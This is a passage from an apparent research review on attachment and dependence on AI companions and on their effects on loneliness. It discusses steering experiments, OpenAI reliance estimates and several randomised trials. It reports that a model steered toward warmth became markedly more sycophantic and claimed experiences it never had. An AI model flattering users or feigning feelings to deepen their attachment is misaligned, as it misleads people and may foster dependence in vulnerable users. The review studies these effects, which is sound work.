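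Among adults, the effect of age seems to depend on what is measured. Younger people in Kirk and colleagues' British survey were more likely to turn to AI for company, but older Replika users in Ciriello and colleagues' sample reported more intimacy with their companion. In one of Guingrich and Graziano's two statistical models, older participants saw Replika as slightly more human, but age did not predict this in the other, more cautious model. So young adults may be quicker to try a companion without being more attached to it than older users.

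Extending this pattern to 14-year-olds would be a mistake. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old differ mainly in their circumstances and in the technology they grew up with. A 14-year-old is also still developing, has less experience of relationships, and may not have had a partner to compare the companion with. These differences could make adolescents more susceptible, and De Freitas suspects they are more susceptible to a companion's appeals for care, but this remains a hypothesis.

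The research on teenagers and AI companions consists mostly of one-time surveys, such as the Danish study of high-school students, and of accounts like the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed. None of these studies follows the same minors over time or randomly assigns what they use. Guingrich and Graziano's youngest participants were 18, Sahandi and Banks's were 19, and the Chinese survey excluded anyone under 18.

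No study has tested whether a 15-year-old is more likely than a 25-year-old to become attached to the same companion after the same amount of use. Such a study would be hard to run, because an ethics board will hesitate to let researchers assign a child a romantic AI companion, and many teenagers would not want to ask their parents for permission. Age limits may still be justified, because lawmakers often have to protect children before the evidence is in. But lawmakers can't cite research on companions to show that the risk changes at 18 rather than at 16 or 21.

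Age limits could provide some of the missing evidence. If a country barred under-18s from companion apps, researchers could compare people a few months below the limit with people a few months above it, who should be alike in most other ways. Any difference in loneliness or time with friends would probably be due to access. Teenagers who lied about their age would make the comparison less reliable, and researchers would learn very little about 13-year-olds from it.

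## From attachment to dependence

A person can be strongly attached to an AI companion without yet being dependent on it. Psychologists who study celebrity fans have a well-known theory of how admiration develops into something like addiction. More recently, Kirk and colleagues used their four-week trial to look for early signs of dependence in people who talk to AI.

### Three levels of celebrity worship

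The theory about fans is called the absorption-addiction model, and the psychologist Lynn McCutcheon and colleagues developed it in the early 2000s. Aruguete, Grieve and colleagues (2024) explain in *The absorption-addiction model of celebrity worship* that some admirers become absorbed in a celebrity's life to make up for something missing in themselves or their social lives. In a few of them, this absorption becomes addictive. The model has three levels:

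- **Entertainment-social.** A fan follows news about a singer and enjoys discussing him with friends.
- **Intense-personal.** She thinks of him as a soul mate and feels his successes as her own.
- **Borderline-pathological.** She would do something illegal if he asked, or spend several thousand dollars on a napkin he had used.

Researchers measure these levels with the Celebrity Attitude Scale, in which people rate 23 statements about their favourite celebrity from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten statements belong to the entertainment-social level, nine to the intense-personal and four to the borderline-pathological. Most fans score low. *Individual Differences in the Association Between Celebrity Worship and Subjective Well-Being* (Zsila, Orosz and colleagues, 2021) reports an average total of 43 out of 115 among 1,763 visitors to a Hungarian news website, or slightly less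 than "disagree" per statement.

The scale is weakest at the extreme end. In the 2021 survey, people's answers to the four borderline-pathological statements were too inconsistent to form a reliable score (Cronbach's alpha = 0.55), and other teams have found the same problem. *Prevalence of celebrity worship* (Zsila, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2024) tested a seven-statement version and merged the intense-personal and borderline-pathological categories because the answers overlapped so much. Decent evidence separates enjoying a celebrity from being preoccupied with one, but not preoccupation from a further, more extreme stage.

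### How many fans score high

The 2024 study was the first to estimate how common celebrity worship is in a general population. Interviewers questioned 2,028 Hungarians aged 18 to 64, chosen to match the country by age, gender, region and size of town. Only 39% had a favourite celebrity. Zsila and colleagues counted anyone who scored at least 26 out of 35 on the short scale as a "celebrity worshiper". They estimated that 4.5% of adults and 8.5% of those under 35 met this threshold.

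These figures probably overestimate problematic attachment. Three of the seven statements are about harmless fun, such as enjoying the company of other fans. Someone who strongly agrees with all three has 15 points and needs only 11 of the 20 available from the four more intense statements. She could get those while disagreeing, on balance, that she has a special bond with the celebrity or feels compelled to learn his habits.

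Zsila, McCutcheon and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *When fandom becomes a problem* with a new scale based on the symptoms of gambling and gaming disorders. Its eight questions cover things like failed attempts to cut down, conflicts with other people and being upset when something prevents contact with the celebrity. An estimated 1.4% of Hungarian adults and 2.3% of those under 35 scored above the cut-off for a problem. The estimate rests on 33 people, and scoring above the cut-off is not a diagnosis.

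In the same study, the strength of a fan's parasocial relationship was only weakly related to how problematic their fandom was (r = 0.18), and the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Fans above the cut-off for problematic fandom rated their bond at 4.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 for other fans. A strong bond therefore seems to be typical of fans with a problem and fairly common among fans without one. Psychological distress (r = 0.45) and a less clear sense of self (r = −0.47 for clarity) were much better predictors. If AI companions are similar, measuring only how close users feel to them will reveal little about who is dependent.

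The links between celebrity worship and poor mental health are consistent but mostly weak. Aruguete and colleagues list associations with problems including depression, anxiety, compulsive buying, eating disorders and excessive daydreaming. In the news website survey, people with higher worship scores had slightly lower well-being (r = −0.07) and self-esteem (r = −0.16). Even the larger correlation corresponds to less than 3% of the variation in self-esteem between people. The newer scale is more strongly linked with distress, but one of its questions is whether the celebrity helps the fan forget real-life problems, and people with more problems may be more likely to agree.

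### Whether fans move up the levels

The main objection to the absorption-addiction model is that it describes a process that unfolds over time, but almost all the evidence comes from questioning people once. Suppose a survey of a singer's fans finds 100 at the entertainment-social level, 30 at the intense-personal and five at the borderline-pathological. Those five may have passed through the other levels, or they may have been intense from the week they first heard the singer, while the other 130 were never going to go any further.

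People with extreme scores usually agree with the milder statements too, but this doesn't show that their attachment began mildly. A fan willing to break the law for a singer will naturally also enjoy hearing about him, whether or not her attachment began with that enjoyment.

Aruguete and colleagues mention one study that followed fans over time, in which people who were extremely attached to a celebrity were generally still so three months later. This shows that strong attachment can last, but not how it began. The news website survey offers weak evidence against steady progression. Seven in ten respondents had admired their celebrity for more than five years, yet the average score was low. Most people evidently still score low after years of admiration, which fits the finding that parasocial bonds form quickly and then change slowly.

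As Zsila and colleagues point out, it is just as uncertain whether obsession with a celebrity causes distress or distress makes people more prone to obsession.

The idea that people progress from one level to the next therefore lacks good support even among fans, and it is untested among companion users. However, the trial in Britain followed people for a month and looked for something a one-time survey cannot detect.

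### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together. People who enjoy a restaurant want to go back, and if the food gets worse they stop going. In addiction, wanting can stay strong even as liking fades, as when a smoker craves cigarettes she hardly enjoys any more.

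Kirk and colleagues looked for this gap between liking and wanting in people who talked to a chatbot. To measure liking, they asked participants after every conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the AI was on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported every Friday by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

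### How the researchers steered the AI

The researchers varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship, much as a drug trial varies the dose. They used steering, a technique that changes the model's internal calculations, because users can get a chatbot to ignore written instructions to be warm or distant.

A language model converts the conversation into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many successive layers before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. From these they worked out a list of numbers, the steering vector, that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added at a particular layer and the second kind more likely when subtracted:

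steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the dose, and the trial used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At −1 it is cold and formal, and at +1 it is very warm, talks about its feelings and claims experiences it has never had.

Before the trials, 297 people rated conversations at different values of λ. As λ rose, they rated the AI as steadily more relationship-seeking, but its coherence stayed about the same. In a separate check, the researchers simulated users who asked the AI to change its style halfway through the conversation. Models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

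Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Participants with a warmer AI therefore also had a more agreeable one, and the trial can't show whether they became attached to its warmth or its agreeableness.

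### Four weeks with a warmer or colder AI

Participants talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. Besides the dose, the researchers randomised the topic of conversation and whether the AI had a memory. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated British policy. Half had an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest had one that started afresh each day. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. Dropout did not differ between the groups, so it is unlikely to explain the results.

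In a second trial, another 1,506 people were randomised in the same way but had only one session with the AI. They answered further questions a month later.

The table shows how much higher people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), averaged over the month. All the scales run from 0 to 100. Every difference except the one in helpfulness was statistically significant.

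| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 |
| Separation distress | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal things | 2.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

Relationship-seeking behaviour made people more attached. Because the researchers assigned it at random, this is strong evidence of cause and effect, much stronger than anything in the research on celebrity worship. Most of the differences are modest, though, and on average participants saw even the warm versions as more of a tool than a friend.

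In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth, at the end of the month, the gap had narrowed to four points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points in all, and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by slightly more. So roughly half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the relationship-avoiding versions, and the rest from people liking the relationship-seeking ones less.

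Meanwhile, separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all the groups, and it rose faster when the AI was more relationship-seeking. People also felt less understood over time, especially by the warmer versions. In most growing friendships, one would expect people to feel better understood as they come to miss each other more.

Wanting without liking is more concerning if the conversations don't do people good. Relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood slightly right after a conversation (by 2.5 points), but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

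#### The dose

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. An AI that claims to have childhood memories may put people off for a similar reason. The study tested only five values of λ, so the real peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

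The researchers also had another model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by almost one point a year, and the typical 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. If the curve holds for other models, making ordinary chatbots a little warmer would increase attachment, and a rule against only the most extreme displays of emotion would still allow the level of relationship-seeking at which attachment peaks.

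#### Memory and topic

Memory had surprisingly little effect, although participants noticed it, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 with summaries and 33 without. It made no significant difference to how much they liked the AI or to their health, and little difference to their attachment. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and AI in general seem slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points).

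This comparison weakens the idea that a shared past drives the early growth of a bond. Hwang and colleagues' Study Bot experiment couldn't test that idea because everyone's chatbot remembered earlier conversations. One possible reason for the result is that warmth creates an illusion of memory, since people whose AI remembered nothing still thought it knew them better if it was relationship-seeking. But a month of short chats produces little worth remembering, whereas the Reddit users who rebuilt their companions' lost memories had much more shared history to lose.

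The topic of conversation mattered more than memory and, for reliance, more than warmth. People who talked about their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. They also became more comfortable sharing personal things. Yet they found their conversations less helpful than the policy debaters found theirs, and no more engaging over the month as a whole.

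#### Saying goodbye

Questionnaires measure wanting poorly, so the researchers also tested whether people would give up time for the AI. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately, with the same pay either way. The 44% who stayed to say goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 versus 36).

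The goodbyes are hard to interpret. Participants said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking versions, but also fairly often to the coldest one, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Some people presumably say goodbye to a chatbot out of politeness. But participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, which suggests that politeness doesn't fully explain the goodbyes.

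### One extra case in 23

These are averages, but dependence happens to individuals, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit what the researchers call a dependency profile, but the trial does not show that a quarter of users are becoming dependent. Wanting rose for 68.2% of all participants and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two changes were unrelated, we would expect 28% of people to show both (0.682 × 0.411). The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they do with most things people enjoy.

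Whether relationship-seeking AI makes the profile more common is a better question, and the researchers could test it by comparing randomised groups. They report an odds ratio of 1.28, meaning that the odds of fitting the profile were 1.28 times as high with relationship-seeking AI as in the comparison group. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

Suppose, for illustration, that 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding AI have the profile. Their odds of having it are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.266. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.28 gives odds of about 0.340 for people with a relationship-seeking AI. Those odds equal a probability of 0.340 ÷ (1 + 0.340), or about 25.4%.

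The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one extra person showing the profile for every 23 who switched from the cold AI to the warm one. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm, though "harm" is too strong a word for this trial because the profile is a pattern in questionnaire answers.

Emotional conversations had almost the same effect as relationship-seeking behaviour, with one extra case for every 23 people compared with policy debates. Among people who had both a warm AI and emotional conversations, there was one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who had neither (odds ratio 1.70). The second figure is arguably more relevant because that combination is the closest to how people use a companion.

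The effects of warmth and emotional topics seem to add up rather than amplify each other. Each adds about 4.3 percentage points on its own, or 8.7 together, which is close to the one extra case in 11 (about 9 points).

The evidence is also stronger for the combined effect than for relationship-seeking behaviour alone. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and the result for relationship-seeking was p = .025. A two-sided test would have given about .05, the conventional threshold for significance. The combined result (p = .002) would be significant under either test.

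### How far the trial supports a claim of dependence

Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" had meant only until Monday, so someone whose feelings had not changed could reasonably have given a higher answer on the fourth. Some participants may also have been sorry that a paid study was over, since 93% said they had enjoyed it.

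This makes the trial poor evidence that wanting grows steadily. It also affects the profiles, because a jump in the last of four ratings is enough to produce an upward trend. The researchers' method also pulls each person's trend towards the group average, so someone whose answers were nearly flat could be counted as wanting the AI more over time.

But the last week cannot explain why people with a relationship-seeking AI were more distressed than people with a relationship-avoiding one, because both groups lost access on the same terms. The evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour increases separation distress is therefore much stronger than the evidence that distress increases over time.

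The dependency profile is also far from a diagnosis, because it depends on the direction of change, not on how distressed someone was. A woman whose distress rises from 5 to 8 out of 100 while her liking falls from 80 to 78 could fit the profile, but a man who stays extremely attached and neglects his job might not. The eight symptoms on the problematic fandom scale, such as failing to cut down, are much closer to what most people mean by dependence.

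Participants also could not show the behaviour that defines dependence. The researchers set how often everyone talked to the AI and paid them for it, so nobody could stay up late talking to it or try to stop and fail. When Guingrich and Graziano's participants were free to choose after three weeks with Replika, most of them stopped using it. People in the British trial who felt more separation distress were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, but they may not act on that intention.

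Comparisons between the two British trials are less reliable than comparisons within them. Kirk and colleagues drew both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one. People willing to talk to an AI every weekday may have been keener from the start, which could partly explain why they said goodbye twice as often. However, relationship-seeking AI increased the wish for future companionship only in the month-long trial. Since the researchers randomised the dose of relationship-seeking in both trials, this at least suggests that repeated contact matters.

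The trial used an old model, Llama-3.1-70B, because steering requires access to a model's internal calculations. Meta released it in 2024, and anyone can download it. It was much smaller than the leading models even at the time of the trial. A more capable companion might stay interesting for longer, so users' liking for it would fall more slowly, and it might also produce stronger attachment. The dose curve could also change shape if people tolerate more warmth from an AI they find convincing.

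Finally, a month is a short follow-up. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* used a 12-month panel, but it examined loneliness rather than whether wanting persists after liking fades.

So the trial provides good evidence that a design choice can increase attachment, and weaker evidence that some people took a first step towards dependence. It doesn't show how many of them would become dependent, or whether they would do so gradually, as in the absorption-addiction model.

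### Emotional reliance among ChatGPT users

Companies can observe people who use a chatbot without being paid to. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI was looking for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of people's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to dependence than to fondness. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of users came to 1.2 million people a week, as ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users.

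The October 2025 rate appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rate. At the October rate, that would be about 1.35 million people. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, OpenAI tested how the new model handles difficult conversations with under-18s, including ones about emotional reliance. The model did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI warns that the scores don't indicate how often such conversations happen.

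The company also estimated in October 2025 that an update had reduced unsuitable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. This estimate measures how ChatGPT behaves and doesn't show whether fewer people are attached to it.

The 0.15% figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI acknowledges that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms, and when real cases are this rare, even a low error rate can make false alarms a large share of the total. For example, if 1,000 out of a million users were truly reliant, the system might catch 800 of them and wrongly flag 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. It would then report 1,500 cases, or 0.15%, and nearly half would be wrong. It would also miss the 200 reliant users whose messages gave no sign of it, such as someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about her novel and has stopped seeing her friends.

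The figure also averages over everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet. In joint research, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that emotional engagement was rare overall and that even among heavy users it was concentrated in a small group. A tiny percentage of all users can therefore be a substantial percentage of the people at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of ChatGPT's users talk to it for company, the share of British adults in Kirk and colleagues' survey who did so with AI every day. If that group included all the reliant users, an overall rate of 0.15% would mean a rate of nearly 4% within the group.

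For the same reason, OpenAI's 0.15% and the trial's 23% don't contradict each other. OpenAI looked for serious signs of attachment among all its users, while Kirk and colleagues counted anyone whose ratings moved in two particular directions, however slightly.

A weekly rate also doesn't show whether the same people are counted each week. If they are, ChatGPT has a fairly small group of users with a lasting problem. If most are new each week, many more people go through a brief period of intense attachment and come out of it by themselves. OpenAI could presumably find out by checking how many users flagged in one month are flagged again three months later. This would also directly test whether people move towards dependence or away from it, which researchers studying attachment to celebrities have rarely been able to do.

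## Effects on loneliness, well-being and contact with people

Horton and Wohl wrote about both the comfort and the risks of parasocial bonds seventy years ago, and studies of media audiences still find signs of each. The prediction for AI companions is therefore both good and bad effects. The trials of AI lasted from 15 minutes to a month, and the longer ones had less encouraging results.

### The parasocial prediction

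Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes*, pooled 17 studies of people's bonds with social media influencers. People with stronger bonds scored higher on positive outcomes such as life satisfaction and self-esteem (r = 0.38), but also on negative ones such as envy and excessive use (r = 0.24). Among the negative outcomes, the clearest link was with problematic or addictive use of social media (r = 0.33), while the link with psychological distress was not statistically significant. These findings are compatible, since a student can enjoy a vlogger's company and still struggle to put her phone down.

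Fourteen of the 17 studies were one-time surveys, so happy people may be quicker to grow fond of influencers. The results also varied widely. The variances that Li, Liu and Liu report imply that a new study of positive outcomes might plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.36 to 0.83. One reason may be that the studies measured very different outcomes. These included financial well-being and support for public mental health services, which was measured in a study that also asked people how close they had felt to the actor Robin Williams before his death.

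The meta-analysis also provides limited evidence about loneliness and teenagers. Li, Liu and Liu planned to make loneliness one of their main outcomes, but none of the 17 studies measured it as an outcome. The correlation for adolescents is much larger than for adults (r = 0.44 compared with 0.15), but it appears to come from a single Spanish survey of 800 children aged 8 to 16. That survey measured only harms (psychological discomfort, problematic use and copying dangerous behaviour), so it can't show whether teenagers also benefit more.

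Stein, Liebers and Faiss (2022) measured loneliness in *Feeling Better…but Also Less Lonely?*. They randomly assigned 151 German speakers to spend a few minutes writing about a favourite media character, writing about a close friend or relative, or solving puzzles. The table shows how much their scores changed on five-point scales. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Task | Loneliness | Negative mood |
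|---|---|---|
| Media character | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Friend or relative | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Puzzles | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Thinking about a character improved people's mood about as much as thinking about a friend did, but only thinking about the friend made them less lonely. The mood result is fragile because the difference between the character and the puzzles was barely significant (p = .047). The loneliness difference between the character and the friend is more convincing (p = .024, d = 0.59, or more than half a standard deviation). However, most participants were not very lonely to begin with, and thinking about a character for a few minutes is a poor substitute for watching the series. In an older experiment that Stein and colleagues cite, thinking about a favourite television host did make young adults feel less alone.

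If companions work like media figures, they should cheer people up but leave them about as lonely as before.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Talking to a chatbot can reduce loneliness in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after the AI, 7.1 after the person and 3.1 after YouTube, though the YouTube drop was not statistically significant. The YouTube group had only 37 people, so this is weak evidence that a chatbot works better than videos. The researchers excluded about half of the original 601 participants for failing comprehension checks, but the results were similar when they included most of them.

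A larger experiment with 1,381 people is more convincing. Everyone talked to the same language model, but the researchers instructed it to act in one of three ways: as a caring companion, a formal assistant that showed no emotion, or a limited assistant that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

| Chatbot | Change in loneliness | Feeling heard (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | −8.7 | 70.6 |
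| Formal assistant | −2.1 | 24.9 |
| Limited assistant | +0.5 | 11.5 |

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the caring behaviour must have caused most of the relief. The formal assistant also replied to what people typed, but it relieved loneliness only about a quarter as much as the caring one. Replying to what people type is therefore not enough by itself to make them feel much less lonely.

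Participants rated their loneliness just before and just after talking to a friendly chatbot, so they might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. To check this, De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment in which they asked about loneliness only afterwards, and the benefit remained. A warm chatbot can probably make people less lonely for at least a few minutes.

### Relief that does not build up

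De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the relief would last by asking people to talk to a caring chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. The chatbot retained details from earlier conversations. A control group only answered the loneliness questions each day. The analysis included the 314 chatbot users and 362 control participants who completed all seven days.

Chatbot users' average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same on each of the next six, so people did not quickly get used to the chatbot.

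But the relief did not accumulate. Loneliness declined by 0.9 points a day among chatbot users and by 1.4 points a day in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people in both groups may have felt cared for because they were asked questions every day. Chatbot users also don't seem to have started their sessions less lonely than the control group. They averaged 36.6 before a session, while the control group scored 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth.

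The abstract describes this as a consistent reduction in loneliness over a week, which is accurate if it means a similar short-lived reduction every day. In a direct comparison of the two groups, chatbot users were about five points less lonely, but they had just finished a chat. They were also more likely to drop out (23% compared with 14%), perhaps because the conversations took more time or because some people disliked them. Matching the remaining participants on demographics gave similar results but couldn't correct for a difference in how much people liked the chatbot.

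### A chatbot or a fellow student

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a longer test led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia (UBC). The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student, chat with a supportive AI called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person were less lonely on the fifteenth day than at the start. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did.

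Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than other students did after writing in their journals, but according to PsyPost these improvements in mood did not lead to a wider sense of belonging. In Stein and colleagues' experiment, a media character also improved people's mood but did not reduce their loneliness.

Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of research by De Freitas and colleagues, reports that chatting with an AI reduced loneliness more than journaling did. The apparent conflict with Li and her colleagues' finding is most likely due to timing. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness right after a conversation, while Li and her colleagues used a standard scale before the study and again on the day after it ended. A chatbot could easily show an advantage right after a conversation but none the day after a study ends.

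Li thinks the students lacked a chance to give something back. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. If she is right, a companion that asked for sympathy might reduce loneliness more than Sam did. But asking for sympathy is also the kind of appeal that De Freitas thinks makes users feel guilty about leaving.

The human pairs may also have benefited from gaining an acquaintance, apart from the texting. According to Metko, they met in person at the beginning and attended the same university, so they might run into each other at lunch. They were also the most likely to keep up the daily routine after the study. The experiment therefore shows that pairing up new students works better than giving them a chatbot, but not how much of the benefit came from the texting. A fairer test of the conversations would pair students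 with strangers in another country whom they would never meet.

### A month of personal conversations in France

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial. The researchers asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, using any AI tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual.

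Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a month-long trial with 12,365 participants. By the end, the people assigned to talk to AI were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. They still rated their conversations as pleasant, so someone who enjoys each chat can't assume that a month of them is good for her.

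This is strong evidence in several respects. Fréget and colleagues chose their outcomes and methods before they had the results. Their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, allowed for effects in either direction. Conversations might help people reflect on their feelings and support their relationships, or they might encourage people to dwell on their problems and see others less. The researchers also planned to correct for the number of outcomes they tested, which makes a chance finding less likely.

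The researchers compared everyone by assigned group, including people who skipped the conversations. This keeps the groups comparable, but the results show the effect of asking people to talk to AI every day. The effect of actually talking to it every day would be larger if many people ignored the request. Participants kept their own record of which days they complied, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

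The effects may also be small. According to the plan's calculations, a trial with 8,000 people remaining at the end could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If the effect on loneliness were that small, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would be lonelier than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 51.7% of the time. The true effects could be larger, but statistical significance in such a large trial doesn't show that they are.

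The main difficulty is that the control group did nothing new. People in the AI group spent a month putting their experiences, feelings and worries into words, which might have made them unhappier even if they had done it in a diary. It may also have made them notice loneliness they already felt. A third group assigned to write about the same subjects would have helped separate the effect of the AI from the effect of writing about them.

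The extra dinners eaten alone are harder to explain as a change in how people saw their lives, because participants reported a number rather than a feeling. The conversations probably didn't take up the time either, since the task was only one brief conversation a day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. For example, a man who has quarrelled with his brother might describe the argument to a chatbot, hear that he was right, and put off calling his brother. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly.

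### Two weeks without AI

Social displacement means giving a companion time and effort that would otherwise go to people. If displacement explains the French results, taking AI away should have the opposite effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.

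Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = .03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they resumed using AI, they were still less lonely (β = −0.16, p = .02).

Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. In their written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. A colleague who asks how to fix a formula may stay for coffee, and ChatGPT removes the reason to ask. If that is what happened, AI can displace social contact without anyone becoming attached to it, and a warning about emotional attachment would not address this.

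The trial complements the French one, because one added AI to people's lives and the other removed it, and both suggest that less AI means less loneliness. But the same objection applies to both, since participants knew which group they were in. People who agree to give up AI for a fortnight may expect to benefit, or may use the time to see more of their friends. It is also a little puzzling that the effect lasted, because if using ChatGPT makes people lonelier, the benefit of a break should fade when they start using it again. Perhaps some participants had got into the habit of asking colleagues instead.

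### A year on Character.AI

None of these trials shows what happens to people who have chosen a companion and keep using it. Zhang and colleagues came closer in *Living with AI Companions*, their year-long study of Character.AI users. They found that intensive early use predicted later use for companionship (β = 0.32). They also asked whether continued use was associated with lower well-being, and whether less contact with people could explain this.

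Their analysis has two steps. In the follow-up survey, people who used the chatbot more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Leaving out the other variables in the model, the results were roughly:

in-person contact = −0.17 × intensity of use

well-being = 0.14 × in-person contact − 0.06 × intensity of use

Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives a very small indirect effect of about −0.02, which is the part of the association that runs through contact with people. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would therefore have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact. The indirect effect was also −0.02 for companionship use and for confiding in the chatbot. Indirect effects along the path from use at the start, through use a year later, to well-being were also very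 small, at −0.02 to −0.03.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't really support their conclusion that reduced contact mainly explains why continued use went with lower well-being. After accounting for contact, the direct association for intensity was −0.06, more than twice the size of the indirect one. It was not statistically significant (p = .074), but this doesn't mean it was zero. Taking both estimates at face value, reduced contact explains only about a quarter of the association.

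The causal order is also uncertain, because the researchers measured contact with people only in the second survey, at the same time as well-being. A user whose closest friends moved away might see fewer people, be less happy and spend more time on Character.AI, even if the chatbot had no effect on her social life.

The well-being measure also makes the link with contact look stronger. Three of its six questions were about loneliness, belonging and social support, so people who see others more often will tend to score higher almost by definition.

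Finally, the study lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues used a standard statistical correction, but it can't fully make up for the loss of 743 people. The study suggests that heavy companion use is weakly associated with less time with others, as displacement predicts. This agrees with Folk and Dunn's year-long panel, in which chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation.

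### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from measuring loneliness at different times. Talking to a warm chatbot reduces loneliness for a short time, and daily conversations bring the same relief each day without making it last longer. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that chatting with an AI doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them, which might explain why the benefit doesn't accumulate. The relief may also weaken over longer periods, because it seems to depend on feeling heard. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and they found no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month.

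The size of the trials matters as well. In a trial with two equal groups, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is approximately:

smallest difference = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ number of people in each group)

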